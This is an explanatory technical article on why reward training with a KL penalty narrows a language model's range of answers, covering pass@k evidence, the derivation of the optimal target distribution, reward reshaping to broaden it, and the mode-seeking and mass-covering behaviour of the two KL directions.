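# Mode-Seeking Objectives and Why Reward Maximization Concentrates Probability

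## What reward training does to a model's range of answers

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the text ends. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all the outputs it could give to that prompt. Developers first fit this distribution to a large body of human writing, then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

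Reward training usually raises the average quality of a model's answers. It also often narrows their range, making some good answers rarer as well as bad ones. Researchers call this mode collapse when the model's probability concentrates on a few of the possible good answers.

### The standard objective

The model in training is the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to output y on prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is the number that training raises. A policy rarely starts from scratch. It begins as a copy of a model that already writes fluently, and a frozen version of that model, the reference model π_ref, remains as a point of comparison. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual objective, which in this notation is to choose the π that maximizes

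E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over the policy's own outputs and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward is at best a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it too far can end up producing nonsense.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(p‖q) is the sum, over all outputs y, of p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)). Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the distributions gives about 0.51, so KL is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The version with the policy first is called the reverse KL, and the other is the forward KL. The labels mode-seeking (fitting some peaks of a target and ignoring the rest) and mass-covering (putting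 some probability wherever the target has any) come from this asymmetry.

If the first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, the move to 90% raises expected reward by 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.37β. The penalty is only 0.037 at β = 0.1, but at β = 2 it is 0.74, which outweighs the gain. An exact formula gives the best distribution for any reward and any β.

Training methods differ mainly in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model to predict those judgments, then train the policy using the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. Direct preference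 optimization (DPO) trains the policy on stored comparisons, without a reward model or scoring of new answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

### Entropy and pass@k

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y). Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has 97% of the probability and the others have 1% each, entropy drops to 0.24 bits.

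The KL penalty already contains an entropy term. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that −KL(π‖π_ref) equals H(π) plus the average of log π_ref under the policy, so the penalty favors both spread and outputs that are likely under the reference model. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives some probability to every output that the reference model could produce. This only rules out probabilities of exactly zero, and a good answer could still become so unlikely that it appears once in a billion samples.

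Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so with p = 20%, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 67%. A benchmark score is the average pass@k over many problems. Evaluators usually draw n ≥ k samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

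Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k depends mostly on the hardest problems, which a model solves only occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore examines the whole pass@k curve. If pass@1 improves while pass@k at large k stays level or falls, training has mostly moved probability among solutions the model could already produce.

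### More accurate on one try, less successful on many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 2,000 Omni-MATH competition problems. They used GRPO, an algorithm that scores each sampled answer against the others for the same prompt. They tested the model on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

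| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH pass@256 (%) | MATH500 pass@1 (%) | MATH500 pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the score with one attempt rose 18 points, about 15 of them in the first 150 steps. The score with 256 attempts (pass@256) fell 5 points, more than 4 of them after those first 150 steps. However, in a comparison of six algorithms on the same data, three finished level with the starting model at pass@256 or slightly above it.

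The starting model's late successes appear to involve sound reasoning, not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 of these problems that the starting model answered correctly, at least one chain of reasoning was sound.

These training runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot have caused their narrowing. Adding one with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reverse-KL penalty narrows the policy, and that training without a penalty does nothing to keep the policy from losing what it already knew.

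In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) examined how solid the finding is. Pass@k values at neighboring k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead tested the whole difference curve at once. Across nine public RLVR models, with answer limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens, only one crossing was statistically significant. It was narrowly so, and not after correction for the number of comparisons. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence. The length limit also distorts the comparison, because starting models tend to write longer answers and a tight limit cuts more of them off. At 8,000 tokens, one starting model had 30.6% of its answers cut off, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

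Yang did confirm a crossing for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using 1,060 fresh competition problems and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The models gained 7.6 and 11.4 points at one attempt and lost about 2 points at 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no supported loss. In controlled runs from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four GRPO variants fell behind the starting model near k = 200. At k = 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, though the crossing passed the strict test for only one of the four. A version trained to imitate written solutions stayed ahead throughout. The effect therefore exists, but it is small where the evidence is strongest, and some models do not show it.

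In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves when such a loss must occur for a policy that mixes solution strategies shared across problems. For example, one strategy might always solve only eight of ten problems, and another always solve only the other two. A policy that uses them 60% and 40% of the time has a pass@1 of 56%. Shifting the mix to 99% and 1% raises pass@1 to 79% but lowers the score with ten attempts per problem from 99.9% to 82%.

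Liu shows that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 lowers success on at least one problem. The curves must cross if the hardest problems can also be solved only by strategies with below-average success. If a more successful strategy also solves those problems, the curves need not cross, which would fit the mixed results from real models. Experiments would have to show whether a network's skills divide up this neatly.

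### Three meanings of collapse

The word "collapse" covers at least three changes in a distribution, and different measurements detect them.

After reward training, a model may give fewer distinct outputs. We can measure this by drawing a fixed number of samples and counting the different ones. In Yang's controlled GRPO runs, the number of distinct final answers per prompt fell from 18.2 to about 4, compared with 8.6 for the model trained to imitate solutions. Part of such a drop is welcome because the count includes wrong answers. We have to count distinct correct solutions to know whether the model has lost anything useful.

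A model may also keep its outputs but exaggerate its preference among those that were already likely. If one correct method had 60% of the probability and another had 30%, and training moves them to 95% and 4%, the model can still use both, but the odds between them have gone from 2 to 1 to about 24 to 1. The share of the most common answer is a rough measure of this effect. In the same GRPO runs, it rose from 51% to between 83% and 85%, though some of that rise comes from better accuracy. Comparing the ratio between two correct outputs before and after training is a cleaner test. Entropy falls both in this case and when outputs disappear, so a drop in entropy is not enough to determine which happened.

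Finally, good outputs may become practically unreachable. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes valid lines of reasoning whose probability shrinks until sampling no longer finds them and training on the policy's own samples can no longer reinforce them. The probability never reaches zero, but if a solution's chance per attempt falls from 1% to 0.01%, its chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%. Entropy barely changes, because an output with a probability of 1% contributes less than 0.07 bits. The loss is easier to detect with pass@k at large k, or by counting the problems that the starting model solves and the trained model never does.

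Yang found that, for each of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models whose curves crossed, 33 of the 1,060 problems had at least one success in 128 attempts before training and none after. Without those 33 problems, the curves don't cross. Nearly all the failed answers finished properly, and more than half of them gave the same wrong result. The change can be uneven even between problems that were equally hard for the starting model. It solved each of two problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the models solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

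Pass@k has limitations too. A policy that produces the same correct proof every time scores 100% at every k, even though its answers don't vary. Pass@k also needs many samples to distinguish low success rates. A test with 256 samples will rarely distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, but with 4,096 samples, the chance of at least one success is 98% at the first rate and 4% at the second.

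A reward-trained model can regain the starting model's entropy without regaining its pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's.

### Questions to put to an objective

The first step in predicting how an objective will affect a model's range of answers is to find the distribution that would maximize the objective if the policy could take any form. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine that distribution, so the use of reverse KL does not by itself explain a model's range. If the distribution is narrow, a perfectly trained model will also give a narrow range of answers.

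Even if the target distribution is broad, the trained model may not match it. A limited model may be able to match only part of the target, and the direction of the divergence then affects which part it fails to match. A network that could match all of the target still has to reach it in a finite number of steps, computed from its own samples, and those steps may favor answers that were common before training. The 450-step run above shows how much the stopping point can matter.

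The reward itself can also put a minority's favored answers at a disadvantage, even before the choice of divergence has any effect, if it is a single score fitted to people who disagree or is left implicit in a preference objective. The test of each explanation is whether the measured counts, ratios and pass@k curves change as it predicts.

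## Working out which distribution the objective asks for

In the two-answer example above, the best policy gives the rewarded answer a probability of 99.995% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 2. Both figures come from a formula for the target distribution, π*, which is the distribution that maximizes the objective for any given reward, reference model and β.

### Deriving the target

Take a single prompt, so that π(y) can stand for π(y|x). Expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's outputs, so the objective J is one sum:

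J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Taking −β outside the sum leaves log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β inside it. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

This would be a KL divergence if the quantities in square brackets added up to 1 over all outputs. They generally don't, so call their total Z and divide each of them by it:

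π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Writing Z · π*(y) in place of the bracket then gives

J(π) = β [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can raise J only by lowering KL(π‖π*). That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique best policy is therefore π*, with a score of β log Z, and maximizing the penalized reward is the same as matching π*. This result requires a positive β, a finite Z, and a policy that can represent any distribution.

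The KL penalty measures how far the policy is from the reference model, while the KL divergence in the last line measures how far it is from the target. The policy is the first argument in both. Reversing the arguments in the penalty would change the optimal policy.

The identity also gives a way to check how close a policy is to its target. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* that a policy falls short of the best possible score by exactly β · KL(π‖π*). When the policy equals the target, the adjusted reward r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every output. Anyone with access to the policy and the reference model can sample a few answers to one prompt and compute this quantity for each. If the values differ, the policy has not reached its target. Their training method shrinks these differences.

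### The reward as evidence

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, used the penalty before it had this explanation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley gave the result its usual interpretation for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022).

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it accounts for the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π* does the same, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the measure of how well a text accounts for the evidence, and Z for the rescaling. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. A text that is 90% likely to be inoffensive keeps 90% of its original weight, and one that is 10% likely keeps 10%. After rescaling, π* is the distribution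 of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Any other reward with a maximum also fits this scheme, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves π* unchanged. Subtracting the maximum makes the highest reward 0, so exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1, like a probability.

β sets how much the evidence counts. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it, a strong penalty makes for a modest update. At β = 0.1, the formula raises each likelihood to the tenth power, as though ten independent judges had all passed the text. The odds between the two texts above, if the reference model found them equally likely, go from 9 to 1 to about 3.5 billion to 1.

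The mathematics is older than its use with language models. Levine (2018) laid out the general framework in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence and notes that the same step justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian updates. Korbak and colleagues used the equivalence to argue that the penalty keeps a language model from collapsing, and so lets RLHF preserve the fluency and diversity of the original model. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text.

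GX-Chen and others later used the same formula to argue that the penalized objective itself produces collapse. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the formula's target ranges from almost identical to the reference model when β is large to concentrated on a single output when β is small.

Korbak and colleagues also drew the distinction made earlier between a bad target and a failure to reach a good one. They admitted that their account gave little help in choosing β. It also did not explain an earlier finding that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) during RLHF. When the policy stays close to the reference model, the formula does imply that reward increases by approximately √(2 · Var(r) · KL), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the reference model. But this relation holds across finished policies with different values of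 β, whereas the finding was about the course of training.

### Comparing any two outputs

Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute. It cancels when we divide the target probability of one output by that of another:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

This ratio rule is the main tool in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper cited at the end of the previous section. We need only two answers' rewards, their reference probabilities and β to predict how training should change the odds between them.

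The rule multiplies the odds between two answers by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.1 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001 the factor is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 0.001 as the penalty weight for a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. A learned reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so with a weak penalty the target can make one of them nearly certain even when the gap is too small for any reader to care about.

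The target depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, and algorithms that rescale rewards during training change the effective β. Reference probabilities can also differ enormously between long texts. If two 500-token answers differ by an average of 0.1 in log probability per token, one is e^50 times as probable as the other under the reference model.

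If two outputs earn the same reward, the last term of the rule is zero, so their probability ratio in the target equals their ratio in the reference model at every β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely in the target relative to a common one with the same reward, as GX-Chen and colleagues stress. An entropy bonus does. If the objective also includes η times the policy's entropy, the target raises each reference probability to the power β/(β + η), which flattens the distribution. With η equal to β, a ratio of 2 to 1 between equally rewarded answers becomes about 1.4 to 1. Unequal rewards still have an exponential effect, but the bonus softens it by replacing β with β + η.

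When the rarer output has the higher reward, the two terms pull in opposite directions, and exactly one β makes the outputs equally likely:

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

Above that value, the more common output is more probable, and below it, the better-rewarded one is. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and a policy that could take any form. One group of good outputs had a reward of 0.75, and a rarer group had a reward of 1. Their log reference probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95, so the formula gives a switch at β ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy put more probability on the common group at β = 0.15 and on the rare group at β = 0.10.

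### Four outputs worked through

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs. A is the most likely under the reference model but has zero reward. B and C have the same positive reward. D has a slightly higher reward, but the reference model rarely produces it.

| | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | | |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
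| Target at β = 1 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Target at β = 0.05 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| Target at β = 0.02 | below 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | 1.20 | 0.004 |

(A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

For β = 1, the four weights are 0.50, 0.30e, 0.15e and 0.05e^1.2. They add up to Z = 1.889, and dividing each by Z gives the row in the table. We can also check the distribution-matching identity with this example. The highest possible score is log Z = 0.636. The untouched reference model has no penalty, so it scores its average reward, 0.51. The shortfall of 0.126 equals KL(π_ref‖π*), as the identity requires.

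B stays twice as likely as C in every row, apart from rounding. D overtakes C at β of about 0.182 and B at about 0.112. Entropy rises before it falls because moderate reward pressure moves probability from the overrepresented A to the others. Entropy also rises among the three rewarded outputs alone, from 0.90 nats in the reference model to 1.04 at β = 0.1, so the increase doesn't come only from discarding a bad answer. The optimum of reward maximization with a KL penalty can therefore spread probability more broadly over good answers than the reference model does, if the better answers were the rarer ones in the reference model.

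Lowering β below 0.1 gains little reward for the entropy lost. Going from 0.1 to 0.02 adds 0.11 to the expected reward and removes almost all the entropy. B still has the positive probability that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* relies on, but a user would see B only about once in 3,700 samples.

Whether a target counts as collapsed also depends on what it is compared with. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure concentration by the chance that two independent answers to a prompt coincide. One divided by that chance gives an effective number of choices, which is 2.7 for the target at β = 0.1. That is more than the 2.2 from deleting A from the reference model and rescaling the rest proportionally, but fewer than the 3 from an even split between B, C and D. The paper also points out that more preference data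 does not fix concentration caused by the objective. Better data would bring the model closer to the same narrow target.

For a prompt with more outputs than anyone can list, a bound can replace the table. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the formula to whole strategies for solving a problem. If the best-rewarded option has reference probability p and leads every other by at least Δ, its share of the target is at least

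p / [p + (1 − p) exp(−Δ/β)]

D leads by 0.2 and starts at 5%, so the bound guarantees it 99% of the target once β falls to about 0.027. If D had started a thousand times rarer, at 0.005%, β would only have had to fall to about 0.014.

The β in a training script can also be misleading. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, so each round penalizes departures from the previous round's policy. Zhang and Zhang prove that T such rounds at β, each trained to its optimum, have the same result as one round at β/T. In the example, one round at β = 0.1 gives D 45% of the probability, a second raises this to 86%, and after five rounds D has 99.96%. In Zhang and Zhang's experiments, refreshing the reference raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 46.6, but the penalty then preserves the original model's range of answers much less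 than β suggests. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen level, and each adjustment also changes the distribution that the policy is approaching.

A training run may stop before it reaches the optimal distribution. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set KL distance from its starting point. When a run stops early, the ratio rule predicts the direction of change more reliably than it predicts the final probabilities.

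### A test with two correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and print the number in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with various values of β and random seeds. In most runs, the model learned to earn nearly the full reward. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward, it ended up printing a single number. That number was usually 1, which the model already favored before training.

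The target does not predict this. The model's outputs also include free-form reasoning, so many different texts end in 1 and many end in 2, but the ratio rule also applies to groups of texts. If every text in two groups earns the same reward, the groups keep their reference ratio. If the starting model's valid answers were 70% ones and 30% twos, a perfectly trained model would give the same mix at any β. If 99% of them were ones, a small sample from the target would look like collapse. That still could not explain runs that settled on 2, since 2 would be less likely than 1 under the target.

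GX-Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the objective induces diversity collapse "by construction", whatever algorithm optimizes it. For unequal rewards and a weak penalty, this follows from the ratio rule. For equal rewards, whether it is true depends on the definition of collapse. They call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability, so a target that leaves a rare correct answer rare fails their standard. But most of these runs eliminated an answer rather than leaving it rare, so the rest of the explanation must lie in how training approaches the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, attributes the pressure to the expected-reward term, which the penalty only opposes, and gradient steps can favor whichever answer is already more probable.

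### Changing the reward to broaden the target

Since the reward helps to determine the target, a developer who wants a broader target can work backward to the reward that produces it. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. They choose a threshold τ above which an output counts as good, and pick as an anchor, z, the good output that the reference model finds most likely. Outputs below the threshold keep their reward. Every other output gets

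r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The rarer a good output is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. Substituting this reward into the formula for π* cancels the output's own reference probability, so every good output gets the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β).

In the four-output example with τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the anchor is B. C's reward rises from 1 to 1.07, while D's falls from 1.2 to 1.18. The target then gives almost exactly a third of the probability to each of B, C and D. MARA thus removes the effect of D's higher reward as well as its rarity, so the developer has to express everything they care about through the threshold. In practice, the method picks the anchor from the current batch. If the reward scale is unknown, it sets the threshold at an upper percentile of the batch's rewards.

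Splitting probability evenly between texts also doesn't split it evenly between ideas. If a checker tests only the final answer, an enormous number of texts with rambling or senseless reasoning would pass, and MARA's exact target would give each of them as much probability as a clear solution. Because training uses samples from the policy, which rarely produces such texts, a real run may never encounter this problem.

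On the 1-or-2 task, many of the MARA runs printed the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. The results on open-ended questions were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model. They compared two versions of MARA, one with the usual reverse-KL penalty and one with a forward-KL penalty, to GRPO and RLOO, another standard algorithm. They then generated ten answers to each prompt in a separate set and scored the answers with a different reward model.

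| Model | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Both versions of MARA produced higher test rewards and more varied wording than ordinary training. Variety of meaning, measured by the average distance between numerical representations of the answers, fell in every trained model and was lowest for reverse-KL MARA. That version's lead in distinct answers is about the size of the statistical error in each figure, roughly 0.25, so only the forward-KL version has a clear lead on that measure.

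The rows for ordinary training don't fit a simple application of the ratio rule. The average training reward rose from 10.9 to about 15, so the reward model's scores varied widely. With a weak penalty, the target distribution should therefore have put nearly all its probability on one answer per prompt. Yet the number of distinct answers hardly changed, and wording became more varied. Either β was large relative to the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, or training stopped well short of the target.

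In a third experiment, on drug discovery, GX-Chen and colleagues had models propose molecules with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 different molecules above the lower reward threshold, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But MARA found only 59 clearly dissimilar groups of molecules, compared with 67 for the standard method, so a target that is even over individual outputs does not necessarily cover more kinds of output.

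MARA's success on the 1-or-2 task shows that changing the target can change where training ends, with the same model and task. It does not show that the ordinary target caused the collapse under the ordinary reward. MARA's penalized reward pulls the policy toward an even split, so chance fluctuations must shift the split a long way before either number disappears from the samples. The ordinary reward pulls it toward the starting model's uneven split, where a smaller shift is enough to remove the rarer number. A sharper test would start with a model that chose 1 and 2 equally often and wrote nothing else. Both rewards would then have the same 50:50 target, so any collapse would have to come from the training process.

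## Mode-seeking and mass-covering: the two directions of KL divergence

As the previous section showed, reward training with the standard penalty minimizes KL(π‖π*), the reverse KL to the target. Machine-learning textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking, and many explanations of collapse stop there. But reverse KL is mode-seeking only under a condition that large language models may not meet.

### How each direction treats an error

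Write p for the target and q for the model. Reverse KL adds up q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y)) over all outputs, and forward KL adds up p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)). The factor in front of the logarithm determines which errors count. Suppose the model gives an output a probability of 0.1 and the target gives it only 0.001. That output contributes 0.1 · ln 100, or 0.46, to the reverse KL and −0.005 to the forward KL. If the target gives the output 0.1 and the model gives it 0.001, the two contributions change places. (Single terms can be negative, although the totals cannot.)

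*E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) describes the extreme cases. The reverse KL grows without limit if the target's probability for an output shrinks to zero while the model's does not, and the forward KL does so if the model's probability shrinks to zero while the target's does not.

Reverse KL also penalizes a model for leaving out outputs, because the probability it takes from one output must go to others, but the penalty is low. If a model copies part of the target in the right proportions and gives the rest zero probability, its reverse KL is −log s, where s is the share of the target's probability in the part it kept. Reverse KL is therefore 0.105 nats if the model drops 10% of the target's probability, 0.69 if it drops half, and 4.6 if it drops 99%. The forward KL is infinite in all three cases.

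Reverse KL, like the penalty toward the reference model, contains an entropy term that favors spread, so it does not reward narrowness as such. Its other term, the cross-entropy −Σ q(y) log p(y), on its own is lowest when the model always gives the target's most likely output. The two terms balance exactly at q = p. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to show that changing the balance makes the optimum a sharpened or flattened version of the target. For example, if the target probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, halving the weight of the entropy term moves the optimum from those values to 78%, 20% and 2%.

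### Fitting one Gaussian to two peaks

The vocabulary comes from variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, showed that several well-known algorithms in the field differ mainly in the divergence they minimize. Minka called the forward KL "inclusive" and the reverse KL "exclusive". Minka also called the reverse KL "zero-forcing" because the approximation has to be zero wherever the target is. Textbooks by Bishop (2006) and Murphy (2012) made the contrast familiar. Their standard illustration fits a single Gaussian, or bell curve, to a distribution with more than one peak.

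For example, the target could be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −3 and 3, each with variance 1. The model is a single Gaussian whose mean and variance we can choose.

Minimizing the forward KL over Gaussians gives the Gaussian with the target's mean and variance, a special case of Minka's result for a broader class of families. The mean is 0. The variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each peak and 9 from the squared distance between each peak and the center. This wide Gaussian covers both peaks and the valley between them, putting 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has about 2%.

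Reverse KL heavily penalizes placing probability in the valley between the peaks, so the best Gaussian sits almost exactly on one peak. The target's density is half the Gaussian's almost everywhere the Gaussian produces samples, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69. A Gaussian on the other peak would have the same divergence, and the starting point determines which peak a gradient method finds. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, the entropy term makes the fitted Gaussian spread out as far as it can within its peak.

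| Fit | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 2.57 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 | 1.42 |

The target's entropy is 2.11 nats, between the entropies of the two fits. The narrow fit has a large forward KL because half of the target's samples fall around −3, where each contributes about 17.3 nats. The other half contribute about −0.7 nats each, so the average is 8.3 nats.

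The two reverse KLs are much closer together. Reducing the variance of a Gaussian centered at 0 to about 7.5 lowers its reverse KL to 0.84, which is still higher than the narrow fit's. If we move the peaks in to −2 and 2, the centered Gaussian becomes the better fit, with a reverse KL of about 0.23 at best, compared with about 0.63 for a copy of one peak. So even with a model this limited, minimizing reverse KL drops a peak only when the peaks are far enough apart.

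Minka's paper also has an example with discrete outcomes, which is closer to text. A variable x is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, and a second variable y always equals x. The approximation has to choose x and y independently. Minimizing forward KL preserves each variable's own probabilities, so it gives 3/8 of the probability to mismatched pairs, which never occur in the target. It also makes the pair (1, 1) nine times as likely as (0, 0), when it should be three times as likely. Minimizing reverse KL gives mismatched pairs zero probability. Because x and y are chosen independently, this requires putting all the probability on one pair, and (1, 1) gives the lower divergence. Minka concluded that neither approximation is better in general, because the right choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to keep.

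### When both directions give the same answer

In both examples, the model cannot reproduce the target, because a single Gaussian has only one peak and two independent variables cannot be guaranteed to agree. If the model could match the target, both directions of KL divergence would have the same unique optimum, q = p, where both are zero.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* illustrates this with two families of models. When GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian, the two directions differed as textbooks describe. They then fitted a categorical distribution, which has a separate adjustable probability for each possible value, and both directions closely approximated the whole target by step 400.

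When a language model predicts a single next token, it resembles the categorical case. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In any one context, it can split its probability evenly between two tokens and give almost nothing to the rest. There is no low-probability region between the two that it must also cover.

But a language model computes its scores for every context with the same weights, so improving the fit in one context can worsen it in another. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, studied this in a toy model that learns to match a "teacher" distribution in each context. Each context has a fixed random vector, and one weight matrix turns these vectors into scores for 64 possible tokens. With few enough contexts, the trained model had almost the same entropy as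 the teacher under either direction of KL. As they added contexts, forward KL produced more entropy than the teacher had, and reverse KL produced less.

With still more contexts, or with teacher distributions spread over too many tokens, reverse KL also raised the model's entropy above the teacher's. When the teacher is nearly flat, the cross-entropy term hardly depends on the model, and the entropy term dominates. So mode-seeking appears in a middle range, where the target is too hard to match but still has pronounced peaks.

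Zucchet and Linderman prove that at a local optimum of forward KL, the average entropy of a softmax model equals that of its teacher plus the remaining forward KL. The same rule holds for the wide Gaussian, whose entropy of 2.57 is the target's 2.11 plus a forward KL of 0.46. They also show that near a perfect match, the two directions give the same gradient to a first approximation. A model that starts close to a target it can represent should therefore learn in much the same way under both.

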